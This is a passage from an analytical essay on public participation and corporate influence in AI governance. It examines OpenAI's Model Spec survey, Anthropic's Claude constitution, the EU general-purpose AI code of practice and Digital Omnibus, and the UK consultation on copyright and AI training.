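The 80% figure measures agreement with an AI model's reading of the Spec, and the Spec is vague enough that a different model might read it differently. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences. The model may have agreed with participants partly because of that training, whatever the Spec says. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, guessing would have scored 50%. The result measures congruence, in the sense used for public policy, because OpenAI had written the Spec before it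 asked anyone.

The disagreements are a better test of influence. OpenAI used two methods to look for patterns in them. In the first, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes to the Spec, and a model judged whether those reasons supported each draft. In the second, a model drafted the changes and tested whether they brought the AI ranking closer to the human one. Staff reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

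Two summaries of OpenAI's announcement on commercial websites, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), list the same adopted change and the same two refusals. Their lists may be incomplete.

| Proposal | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Reworded the rule to say that it applies whatever the topic, politician or party |
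| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many favoured more of it | Declined, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share favoured allowing it | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified a permission that the Spec already gave. OpenAI did not change course on the two proposals that would have altered what the models do. The case of erotica also shows how hard it is to detect the participants' influence. According to OwnYourAI, their view matched a position OpenAI already intended to take. If the company later permitted erotica, it would be doing what the participants wanted, but it might well have done so without asking them.

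OpenAI had a serious argument for overruling the participants on political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time. A message tailored to one undecided voter looks harmless, but offering the same service to every campaign could amount to mass manipulation. However, OpenAI chose the survey prompts and gave participants no chance to consider this wider risk, then cited it as a reason not to follow their answers. The mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys similarly answered without knowing what other options they had.

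OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals to ask whether it had understood their views. It lists this as a limitation, along with the small sample and the possibility that so much automation would make the process seem less legitimate.

### What happens to disagreement

A second publication from the same survey, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), released the criteria that participants had written and rated for individual requests. Ratings ran from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the full dataset had around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per request.

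One request comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but in a neutral tone and without scolding. The short version omits both preferences, and with them the dispute over whether a chatbot should moralise. It sensibly instructs the model to warn of the legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women in leadership and not encourage men-only advertising.

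Polis scoring had a similar effect in Anthropic's experiment. A model can give only one answer at a time, so somebody has to reduce many opinions to a few rules, and the easiest way is to keep the opinions most people share. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of participants' dominant perspectives, and they published the full version so that others could study the conflicts.

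They also tested whether the criteria predict which answers people prefer. In a follow-up study, 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers scored differently on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right.

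OpenAI offers CoVal as a tool to diagnose how models behave and where people disagree. Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria represent the participants, not the company, and they did not tie the results to any change in the Model Spec. The publication makes disagreement easier to see, but it does not give the people who disagreed any more power.

### Claude's constitution of January 2026

In the same month, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, replacing the list of short principles with a long document that explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic treats it as "the final authority" on how Claude should be and behave, and any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with it. It covers the company's mainline models, but not necessarily those built for special purposes.

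Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the main author of the document, which is more ambitious than the one it replaced. Several colleagues wrote or revised parts. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. It had put its 2023 principles to a sample of the public, but it did not do so with this document.

Anthropic argues that publishing the document lets people see which of Claude's behaviours are intended, make informed choices and give useful feedback. Someone who dislikes an answer, for example, can check whether it reflects the company's policy or a failure of training. The company also has a commercial interest in the document. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has worked hard to present Claude to businesses as the safer choice, in part because of Constitutional AI. Anthropic says the document reflects its current thinking and will change.

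*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* makes the main objection from legal scholarship, which is that the document has a "political community deficit." The paper argues that a wiser or more generous text would not fix this, because the people subject to it would still have no standing to change it.

One reply is that "constitution" is just a name, and that a company may write instructions for its own product, as a carmaker does. This works for customers, who can switch to another model. It works less well for people whose job applications or benefit claims an office handles with Claude, because they did not choose the product and may not know that anyone is using it. But anyone who raises the objection must also say who counts as affected. Claude has users in many countries, and the 1,002 Americans consulted in 2023 had no better claim to speak for Kenyans than Anthropic's staff do.

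### Why the companies keep the last word

Anthropic says it has authority over Claude because existing laws and norms make it responsible for Claude's training and oversight, not because it has special wisdom. Somebody has to be able to correct a model that goes wrong, and a public vote cannot do that at short notice. This is a good reason for the company to keep control of training, but a weaker reason for it to write all the principles, since a body can be responsible for carrying out rules that others have made, as most government departments are.

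OpenAI's reasoning is that its staff can weigh risks that do not appear in survey data, such as whether a model can reliably infer what a user intends and whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale abuse. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change, and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed text to the Spec, and OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version. However, its survey report opened by saying that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, while the people who approve the Spec all work for OpenAI.

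OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt the public's proposals for the higher levels of the Spec. The highest levels include the hard rules that neither users nor businesses can override. Caution about changing these rules is reasonable because they are mostly there to prevent serious harm, but it means that the public has the least influence over the most binding rules.

One proposed remedy for several faults in the surveys is a standing citizens' council, in which ordinary people would review AI constitutions like Claude's. Members would have time to hear about mass persuasion before they voted on political content. They could argue with each other, which neither company's participants could do. They could also decide what a model should do when two principles conflict, which Huang and colleagues left to the model and said would need much more human input. Finally, they could check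 whether the final wording said what they had meant.

Such a council's power would depend on what happened when the company disagreed with it. If the company could overrule the members, they would be advisers, at the level of participation Arnstein called placation, and the company could use their presence for participation washing. If the company needed the council's consent to change the text, the members would have something close to delegated power. Neither company has a strong commercial reason to grant that on its own, because a rival without a council could change its rules more quickly. A council with a veto would probably require a law, and a legislature would then have to decide which country's citizens sit on it.

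### The five questions

| Question | Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Claude's constitution, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | The researchers, though participants could add statements | OpenAI, which selected the requests and supplied the answers | Anthropic |
| Who took part? | About 1,000 Americans who already knew of generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | Anthropic's staff, outside experts and earlier Claude models |
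| What force did the input have? | It determined a research model and added one principle to Claude's list | It led to at least one clarification | Advice to the authors |
| Whose preference prevailed in a conflict? | Contested statements mostly dropped out | OpenAI's, on tailored political content and erotica | Anthropic's, since it had the final say |

The consequences fall on a much larger group than any of these, including users and people who never open a chatbot, such as voters who receive a campaign's messages or applicants whose letters a model summarises.

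Public participation had some effect, since the disability principle did reach Claude. Whether the wealthy got their way is harder to assess. Neither company reported its participants' preferences by income, and the preferences that prevailed belonged to employees, who may or may not have been doing what investors wanted. OpenAI's two refusals overruled the public, even if they were meant to protect it, but they do not look like simple profit-seeking, because tailored political messages and erotica would both presumably have found paying customers.

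Both surveys also covered only how a model should respond. Huang and colleagues say their method does not cover organisational or governance decisions, and worry that it could distract from public input into those decisions. OpenAI asked about its Model Spec, while a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, covers the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. Neither survey asked participants whether the company should build or release a more capable model. A participant in 2023 could have submitted a statement on Polis that Anthropic should stop, but the researchers would probably have removed it as irrelevant because it cannot be rewritten to begin "Choose the response that".

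## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public for advice voluntarily and were free to ignore it. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act, in force since August 2024, also imposes legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many different tasks. All providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and most must document their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers specific to very capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

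A code of practice fills in many details that the Act leaves open, such as which risks a provider has to test for and how. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. But signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. So the people who write the code largely decide what the law requires in practice.

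### Thirteen drafters

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, appointed 13 outside experts to write the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests. The experts chaired four working groups and revised the text after each round of comments. An opening consultation received 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft received 354.

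Formally, everyone except the 13 drafters was an adviser, whether Google or a children's charity, which puts them all on the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder. Their advice could still change the text. The first draft had required a company's safety report on a model to match what the company used internally when deciding to release it. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and that legal departments might start vetting research on risks before staff could do it. The drafters removed the requirement and published the reasons, but they did not name the respondents, so readers cannot tell who influenced the change.

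The drafters also worked within limits that others had set. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, traces these limits to a 36-hour negotiating session in December 2023. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. They say that after long industry lobbying, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose AI and left safeguards for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code. If that is right, the most important choice came before the consultation opened, and participants could discuss only the contents of a voluntary code.

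### Access to the drafters

The investigation draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some anonymous. More than 1,000 parties had expressed interest in the process. The companies that build the models got their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited.

About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources told the investigators that they never received the minutes organisers had promised either. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through the online tool Slido and voted for one another's. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could send emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants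 and did not get one, so she copied names from her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own, but did not get one until after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

A Commission spokesperson told Kroet, for the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the second draft, in which the chairs openly list provider workshops alongside the working groups and surveys. It is harder to know how much the workshops changed the text, because what companies said in them is not public.

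There is a decent case for meeting the companies separately. They know how their models work and what a test costs, and they would have to carry out whatever the code required. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, and he thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. This was true by headcount, but talking with the person writing the text gives a participant more influence than submitting a question that is read out only if other people vote for it.

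The companies also had leverage because the code needed their signatures, and equal speaking time would not have changed that. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative said that without them the code would be "a joke". Drafting continued, however, after the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out.

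The investigators also object to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. One of the consultants, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. An academic expert on conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties do not automatically create a conflict but may be a problem for democracy. The investigation contains no example of a consultant distorting a comment, so the ties justify little more than suspicion.

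### Discrimination moves down the list

The clearest test of whose advice counted is one item in the list of systemic risks. The second draft named five risks that every signatory with a model in the top class had to assess:

- large cyber-attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation on a large scale
- loss of human oversight
- large-scale illegal discrimination, as when many employers or agencies rely on one biased model

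A second tier covered other risks, such as threats to privacy, which signatories only had to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

The investigators saw confidential papers to member states in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, for putting discrimination in the weaker tier. The drafters moved it there in the third draft, published in March 2025.

| Version | Place of discrimination | What a signatory had to do |
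|---|---|---|
| Second draft | One of five selected systemic risks | Always assess it |
| Third draft, as Corporate Europe Observatory describes it | A risk "for potential consideration" | Check for it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final code, July 2025 | An example of a wider risk, outside the four specified ones | Draw on it when compiling a list of possible systemic risks |

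The identical wording is good evidence that two rival companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but not that they persuaded the drafters. The drafters also had a legal reason to move the item. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while even a small, outdated model can rank women's job applications below men's. The drafters seem to have taken this argument seriously. When the final text was published, the drafters responsible for safety urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to "risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

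But the legal definition had not changed between the second draft and the third, and in the second draft, the drafters had considered discrimination compatible with it. They changed their minds in about three months. The companies had asked for this change, had access to the drafters and could refuse to sign, so they probably contributed to it, perhaps by supplying the legal argument. Minutes of the workshops would show whether the drafters were already having doubts.

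### The final code

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. The main list of risks in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* has shrunk to four and still omits discrimination. Under an appendix, signatories "will draw upon" risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes when they compile their own lists. The appendix also treats discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, as the second draft did.

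A hypothetical provider suspects that its new model marks down applicants with foreign names. Under the second draft, it would have had to treat this as a systemic risk and analyse it. Under the final code, it lists discrimination as a possible systemic risk and considers whether the risk is specific to the model's advanced capabilities. If it concludes that older models have the same fault, it probably doesn't have to analyse the risk further. Van der Geest complained that the third draft would leave such judgements to providers, and the final code still largely does.

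The appendix is somewhat firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". Civil society groups had protested about the third draft in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission to express "great concern". Their objections may be why discrimination was partly restored to the code. As with Google and Microsoft, the evidence is that a request was followed by a matching change, so anyone who accepts it for the companies should accept it here too.

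The companies didn't get everything they wanted. A person at a non-profit who followed the talks told the investigators that the industry had pushed back against outside evaluation of its models. The final code still requires independent external evaluators, unless a new model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

The same person said that the pushback was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". On copyright, the companies got more of what they wanted, at least up to the third draft. A duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets obtained from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringement.

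According to the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed the code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The concessions were therefore not enough for every large company. By refusing, Meta gave up only the benefits of signing, because the Act applies to it either way.

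The drafters of the safety chapter defended it as the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote that it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They did not address the complaints about access. They were more worried about enforcement, and recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff and recruit in California, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done.

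### Eight proposals in the Digital Omnibus

Four months after publishing the code, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 consisted of two bills, one on AI and one mainly on data protection. Only the AI bill has become law. The other would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the rules on cookies, which websites use to track visitors.

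In January 2026 the same two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*. The paper compares eight proposed changes with the lobby papers of technology companies and their trade associations, including CCIA, DigitalEurope and Dot Europe. The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, summarises the result as seven matches out of eight. The paper attributes the eighth change, on decisions made by computer alone, mainly to insurers.

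| The Commission's proposal | Who had asked for something similar | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the AI Act's high-risk rules | CCIA, DigitalEurope, Meta | Law, with fixed dates |
| Let developers of any AI system use sensitive data to detect bias | Google, ITI (a trade association) | Law, where strictly necessary |
| Stop registering systems that companies exempt from the high-risk rules | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | Not adopted as proposed |
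| Narrow the definition of personal data | DigitalEurope, Microsoft | Pending; governments kept the definition but added a clarification |
| Treat AI training on personal data as a legitimate interest | CCIA, DigitalEurope | Pending; governments in favour |
| Limit abusive requests by people for their own data | Google, the German government | Pending; governments support a version |
| Move cookie rules into the GDPR | Google, Microsoft | Pending; governments refused the move but widened the exceptions |
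| Allow more fully automated decisions | Insurance Europe | Pending |

The campaigners also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose by a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. They counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament in the current term, against one in the previous term. These figures help measure lobbying effort, but the spending covers every issue the industry lobbies on in Brussels, and the far-right groups are larger than before, so neither figure shows what the lobbying achieved.

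The Commission said it "firmly rejects" the allegations, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*. It called its process transparent and said civil society, small firms and universities had equal opportunities to contribute. CCIA denied that its own meetings with far-right members had increased and would not discuss its member companies' lobbying. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* records that Google, Meta and Microsoft were invited to respond but did not.

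The Good Lobby says that the Commission skipped public consultation and impact assessments. The claim about consultation is overstated, because many of the industry texts that the campaigners quote come from the Commission's own website for public comments, which was open to anyone. The claim about assessments is stronger. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports that the Commission fast-tracked the data bill without assessing its effects on fundamental rights.

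### Does matching text show influence?

Matching texts show that the Commission proposed what the industry wanted but, like the win rates in American policy, they do not by themselves show that the industry influenced the outcome.

Some of the matches are closer than others. Google had asked the Commission to govern cookies under the GDPR and to exempt websites that measure their own audience from asking for consent. The Commission proposed to move cookies that handle personal data into the GDPR and included that exemption. The similarity is close enough to suggest a connection. The match on requests for personal data is much looser, although both changes would favour companies. Google wanted to be able to refuse requests that take disproportionate effort, whereas the Commission proposed to allow refusal when people make them for purposes other than protecting their data.

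Two texts can also match because they share a source. DigitalEurope wanted the EU to clarify that coded data are not personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone from them. The Commission proposed almost exactly that. But Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* describes the change as meant to reflect existing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which both lobbyists and officials had read.

The campaigners' analysis also can't show how often the industry succeeds, because it doesn't count the requests that failed. The campaigners started from what the Commission had proposed and looked for earlier requests that resembled it. If an association made 100 requests and the Commission granted seven of them in a package of eight changes, the campaigners would find seven matches out of eight and miss the 93 requests that failed.

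The same method can also make the other side appear to have won. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported in principle the use of sensitive data to detect bias, but insisted that it be strictly necessary. The final law requires strict necessity, but explains this as an extension of conditions already in the AI Act, so the match doesn't show that the authorities influenced it.

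The matches are still fairly good evidence of whose preferences the Commission's proposals followed, because digital rights groups opposed these changes and the proposals mostly favoured the companies over those groups. They are weaker evidence of what most Europeans want, since the campaigners compared the proposals with lobby papers and not with opinion surveys.

### Other reasons for the delay

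The AI Act calls some uses of AI high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. Its rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus on AI, gives late preparation as the main reason for postponing them. Neither the technical standards that tell companies how to comply nor the national authorities meant to check compliance were ready. This is the lawmakers' own justification, but it has substance, because companies cannot follow unfinished standards.

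The industry made the same argument. CCIA wanted the rules delayed until at least 12 months after the standards or guidance became available. The late standards could therefore explain both the industry's request and the law that delayed the rules. But they do not fully explain the law, because the EU could have kept the date and enforced the rules leniently at first, or delayed them for six months. Lobbying may well have affected the length of the delay, even if there would have been some delay without it.

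Governments also pressed for both stricter and looser rules. When Cyprus led the negotiations among member states, its first compromise restored several duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. But by February 2026, none of the negotiators still seemed to oppose a delay in principle, according to *KI und Datenschutz*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org. Germany pushed for the limits on requests for personal data after a Google paper had urged it to weaken the same part of the GDPR, so Google may have influenced its position.

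Washington's influence is also hard to separate from the companies'. In April 2025 the United States Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code and urge a pause to the AI Act. President Trump had already threatened tariffs over European taxes and fines on American technology firms. The campaigners think the companies used the American government as a weapon. They may have, but the administration is hostile to EU regulation and fond of tariffs, so it may not have needed much persuading.

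These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet separated their effects. The main evidence for corporate influence on both the code and the Omnibus comes from campaign groups that want stricter rules and chose what to quote. Their most checkable claims hold up well, since the second draft and the final code confirm that discrimination was dropped from the mandatory list, and the dates in the law confirm the delay. But the official texts and the law firms' comparisons don't show why these changes were made, and the campaigners' interviews and leaked papers still need to be checked independently.

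### What the elected bodies changed

The Commission's bill linked the new start date for the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, which was close to what the industry had asked for. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, replaced this with fixed dates, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery.

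They also rejected the Commission's proposal to drop a registration duty. The Act lets a company decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk, but it required the company to list such systems in a public database so that others could check. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* confirms that the adopted law contains a registration requirement. One of the three changes to the AI Act that the campaigners had matched to industry requests therefore failed, and the other two passed with amendments.

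The law also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council added it after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and minors. Legislators evidently responded to public anger within a few months, whereas the standards on discrimination and hiring had progressed slowly for years.

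Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the law expands the AI Office's enforcement powers but relaxes some requirements for companies. They no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support this understanding. Firms somewhat above the size limit for small businesses also get some of the same relief as small businesses.

Parliament passed the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Harari asked his readers whether they had ever voted about the internet. Europeans' elected representatives did at least vote on this law, but that does not show that many voters knew about it, or that the members who voted for the delay were following their voters' wishes.

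In October 2026 the Council backed the clause in the data bill that would presume a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data but added an article on coded data, which noyb regards as narrowing the definition in practice. Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. The campaigners had warned in January that conservatives and the far right might form a majority to pass the bill, but by October the far-right groups were increasingly opposed to it.

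The high-risk rules will not yet protect someone whose job application an AI system rejects in early 2027, although under the original Act they would already apply by then. The GDPR still entitles her, with some exceptions, to have a human involved in a decision that seriously affects her. The Commission's pending bill would widen those exceptions.

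## The British consultation on copyright and AI training

In December 2024 the British government asked the public whether AI developers should be free to train models on copyrighted work without permission. Developers train models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them copied from the internet without a licence. British law forbids such copying in the UK unless an exception applies, and the exceptions are narrow. The main one for data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, covers only non-commercial research.

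The largest developers told the government that they train their models abroad, usually in the United States, where courts have yet to settle whether copying works for training is lawful. A new exception in British copyright law might therefore matter more to small British firms, which can't easily move their training overseas.

### Four options

The consultation ran for ten weeks and offered four options. The shares below come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) and the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

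| Option | Effect on copyright | Support in online replies | Support with emails included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Stronger copyright, with a licence required in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2 | A broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out | 0.5% | Very low |
| 3 | An exception for data mining from which rights holders can opt out, with transparency measures | 3% | 3% |

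The government received 11,520 responses, about 10,100 through an online survey and 1,410 by email. The well-known figure of 88% support for option 1, which would require licences in all cases, leaves out the emails. Many of those preferred option 0, which would leave the law unchanged, or named no option. But the two options are close, because many supporters of option 1 were happy with the existing law and mainly wanted help enforcing it. About nine in ten respondents therefore opposed any new exception for AI training.

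The government had said it preferred option 3, which resembles an exception in EU law. It would let a company copy any work it could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out in a machine-readable form, such as a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid. Instead of being asked for permission, a photographer would have to opt out, and she might not control every website that carries her pictures.

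Many creators feared that small rights holders would rarely manage to opt out. Several AI developers, who preferred option 2, feared that opting out would become so easy and common that the exception would be useless to them. The government admitted it could not forecast how many works would remain available.

Ministers also shaped the debate by announcing a preference before anyone had replied. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, later told a UK Parliament committee that it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model". Several respondents proposed narrower exceptions for research, but most of the argument was about the opt-out.

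### What the 88% can show

People chose whether to answer the consultation, which statisticians call self-selection. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, of whom 500 are musicians. A rule requiring licences has the support of 95% of the musicians and 40% of everyone else, or 43% of the whole town. If 200 musicians and 20 other residents answer a consultation, and each group's replies match its views, 198 of the 220 replies, or 90%, will favour the rule. Twice as many replies in the same proportions would still give 90%, so a larger consultation would be no more accurate. Choosing participants by lot avoids most of this bias.

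DSIT attributes the British result in part to the large number of replies from individual creators and the creative industries. Most replies from the technology sector favoured option 2 or 3, so the overall percentages depend on how many people from each sector replied and are not an estimate of British public opinion.

More than 3,000 responses followed templates written by campaigning organisations. If 3,000 of these came through the online survey and all backed option 1, removing them would lower its support from 88% to about 83%, so template responses do not explain the result. People who use a template may also agree with it. A bigger problem is that each response counted equally, whether it came from a body representing an industry, such as UK Music or techUK, or from an illustrator who had copied a template.

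The replies are better evidence of what each sector thinks than of what the country thinks. Creators rejected the opt-out by such a wide margin, and so many of their trade bodies agreed, that it seems unlikely many creators silently favoured it. Respondents also explained how the plan might fail, which a poll would have captured poorly. About 80 officials read all the replies, after the government promised not to use AI for the task.

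Self-selection has an advantage if, as Angell and Huseby argue, people with more at stake should have more say. An illustrator who may lose her income has a stronger reason to reply than somebody who might get a slightly better chatbot. But replying also depends on hearing about the consultation and having time to answer, so the busy parents Harari describes were presumably missing. The government also acknowledged that the replies might not represent all the sectors that use AI.

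### The fight over the data bill

While the consultation was open, Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, tried to use the bill to impose copyright and transparency duties on AI companies. According to LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row*, peers wanted rights holders to be able to see when their work had been used and by whom.

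The government blocked the amendments, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) describes the eventual compromise, in which the government agreed to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on copyright and AI by 18 March 2026. Creators therefore got a deadline for the government in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but no new duty for AI companies.

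Creators also campaigned outside Parliament. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) names Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa as leading figures, and describes a silent protest album by more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted in LBC's *Tech Secretary will not be ‘forced’ to choose one side* (2025) that neither side would force him to choose. He later said he had gone back to the drawing board. Liz Kendall replaced him in September 2025 and said that creators "rightly want to get paid" (Complete Music Update, 2025).

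### No exception and no new duties

In its March 2026 report, the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Kendall said the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" it. The government also cited gaps in the evidence and unresolved court cases abroad, so opposition may not have been the only reason. But it had known about much of this uncertainty when it first backed the exception, and the scale of the opposition was new.

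The government did not adopt option 1 either. It promised to work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data, which might inform later legislation, and decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. British copyright law on AI training stayed the same, which was in effect option 0, chosen by a tenth of respondents.

Creators blocked a change they opposed but did not get the transparency law that most of them wanted. Blocking a change is weaker evidence of influence than winning a new law, since many proposals fail anyway, as in Gilens and Page's data. But the government had announced its plan before the campaign and dropped it afterwards, which is unusually good evidence that the opposition made a difference.

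The government could also still return to the opt-out exception. Mann (2026) reported in *UK Lords warn of AI impact on creative industries* that a House of Lords committee had asked the government to rule out the exception, decide its policy within a year and make transparency a legal duty. In May the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, complained that best practice would not "enable robust enforcement".

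Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and by the autumn he had not clearly set out a policy on AI and copyright, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026). He convened the summit to discuss draft "Manchester Principles", under which developers would need permission to train on a work and would have to credit it. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to a minister dated 13 October, the chair of the Commons culture committee asked who was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would open a consultation on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's face or voice. The consultation had been due that summer.

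News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) reports that in early December the government had still not formally ruled out an exception for commercial data mining, and technology companies were still lobbying for one.

### Who met ministers

Technology companies had plenty of access to the government before and during the consultation. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between ministers and executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft from July to December 2024. Senior officials met the same companies another 47 times, and ministers held 24 meetings with two technology lobby groups.

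Stacey and Milmo (2025) found in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* that Kyle met people close to or representing the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) reported 15 more meetings with American technology companies or their representatives from January to March 2025. The consultation was open for most of those three months.

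These totals cover every subject, including online safety and investment. DSIT recorded Kyle's first meetings with Apple, Amazon and Meta, on 9 July 2024, as introductions to discuss technology and online safety. The totals also leave out meetings with the creative industries, which had their own department, the culture department (DCMS). Its records show that Nandy met the Creative Industries Council, Netflix and the head of the BBC in April 2025 (DCMS, 2025). The counts therefore show that large technology companies met ministers often, but not that they had more access than the creative industries on copyright.

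Even so, some of the access was unusually useful. Weeks after the 2024 election, the government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its new AI policy, according to documents that Democracy for Sale obtained. This was before the consultation, when officials could still decide which options to offer and which to prefer. If the companies influenced the choice of option 3, they most likely did so during this period. But the meeting counts don't show that they did, and officials could also have copied the EU.

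After the protests, the government brought both sides together in ministerial roundtables and four working groups with more than 50 members, including AI developers and experts from music, publishing and film. People without an organisation behind them had less access, including those in technology. UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, told Stacey and Milmo that ministers' closeness to the largest companies was squeezing out smaller ones.

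### Tech companies against record companies

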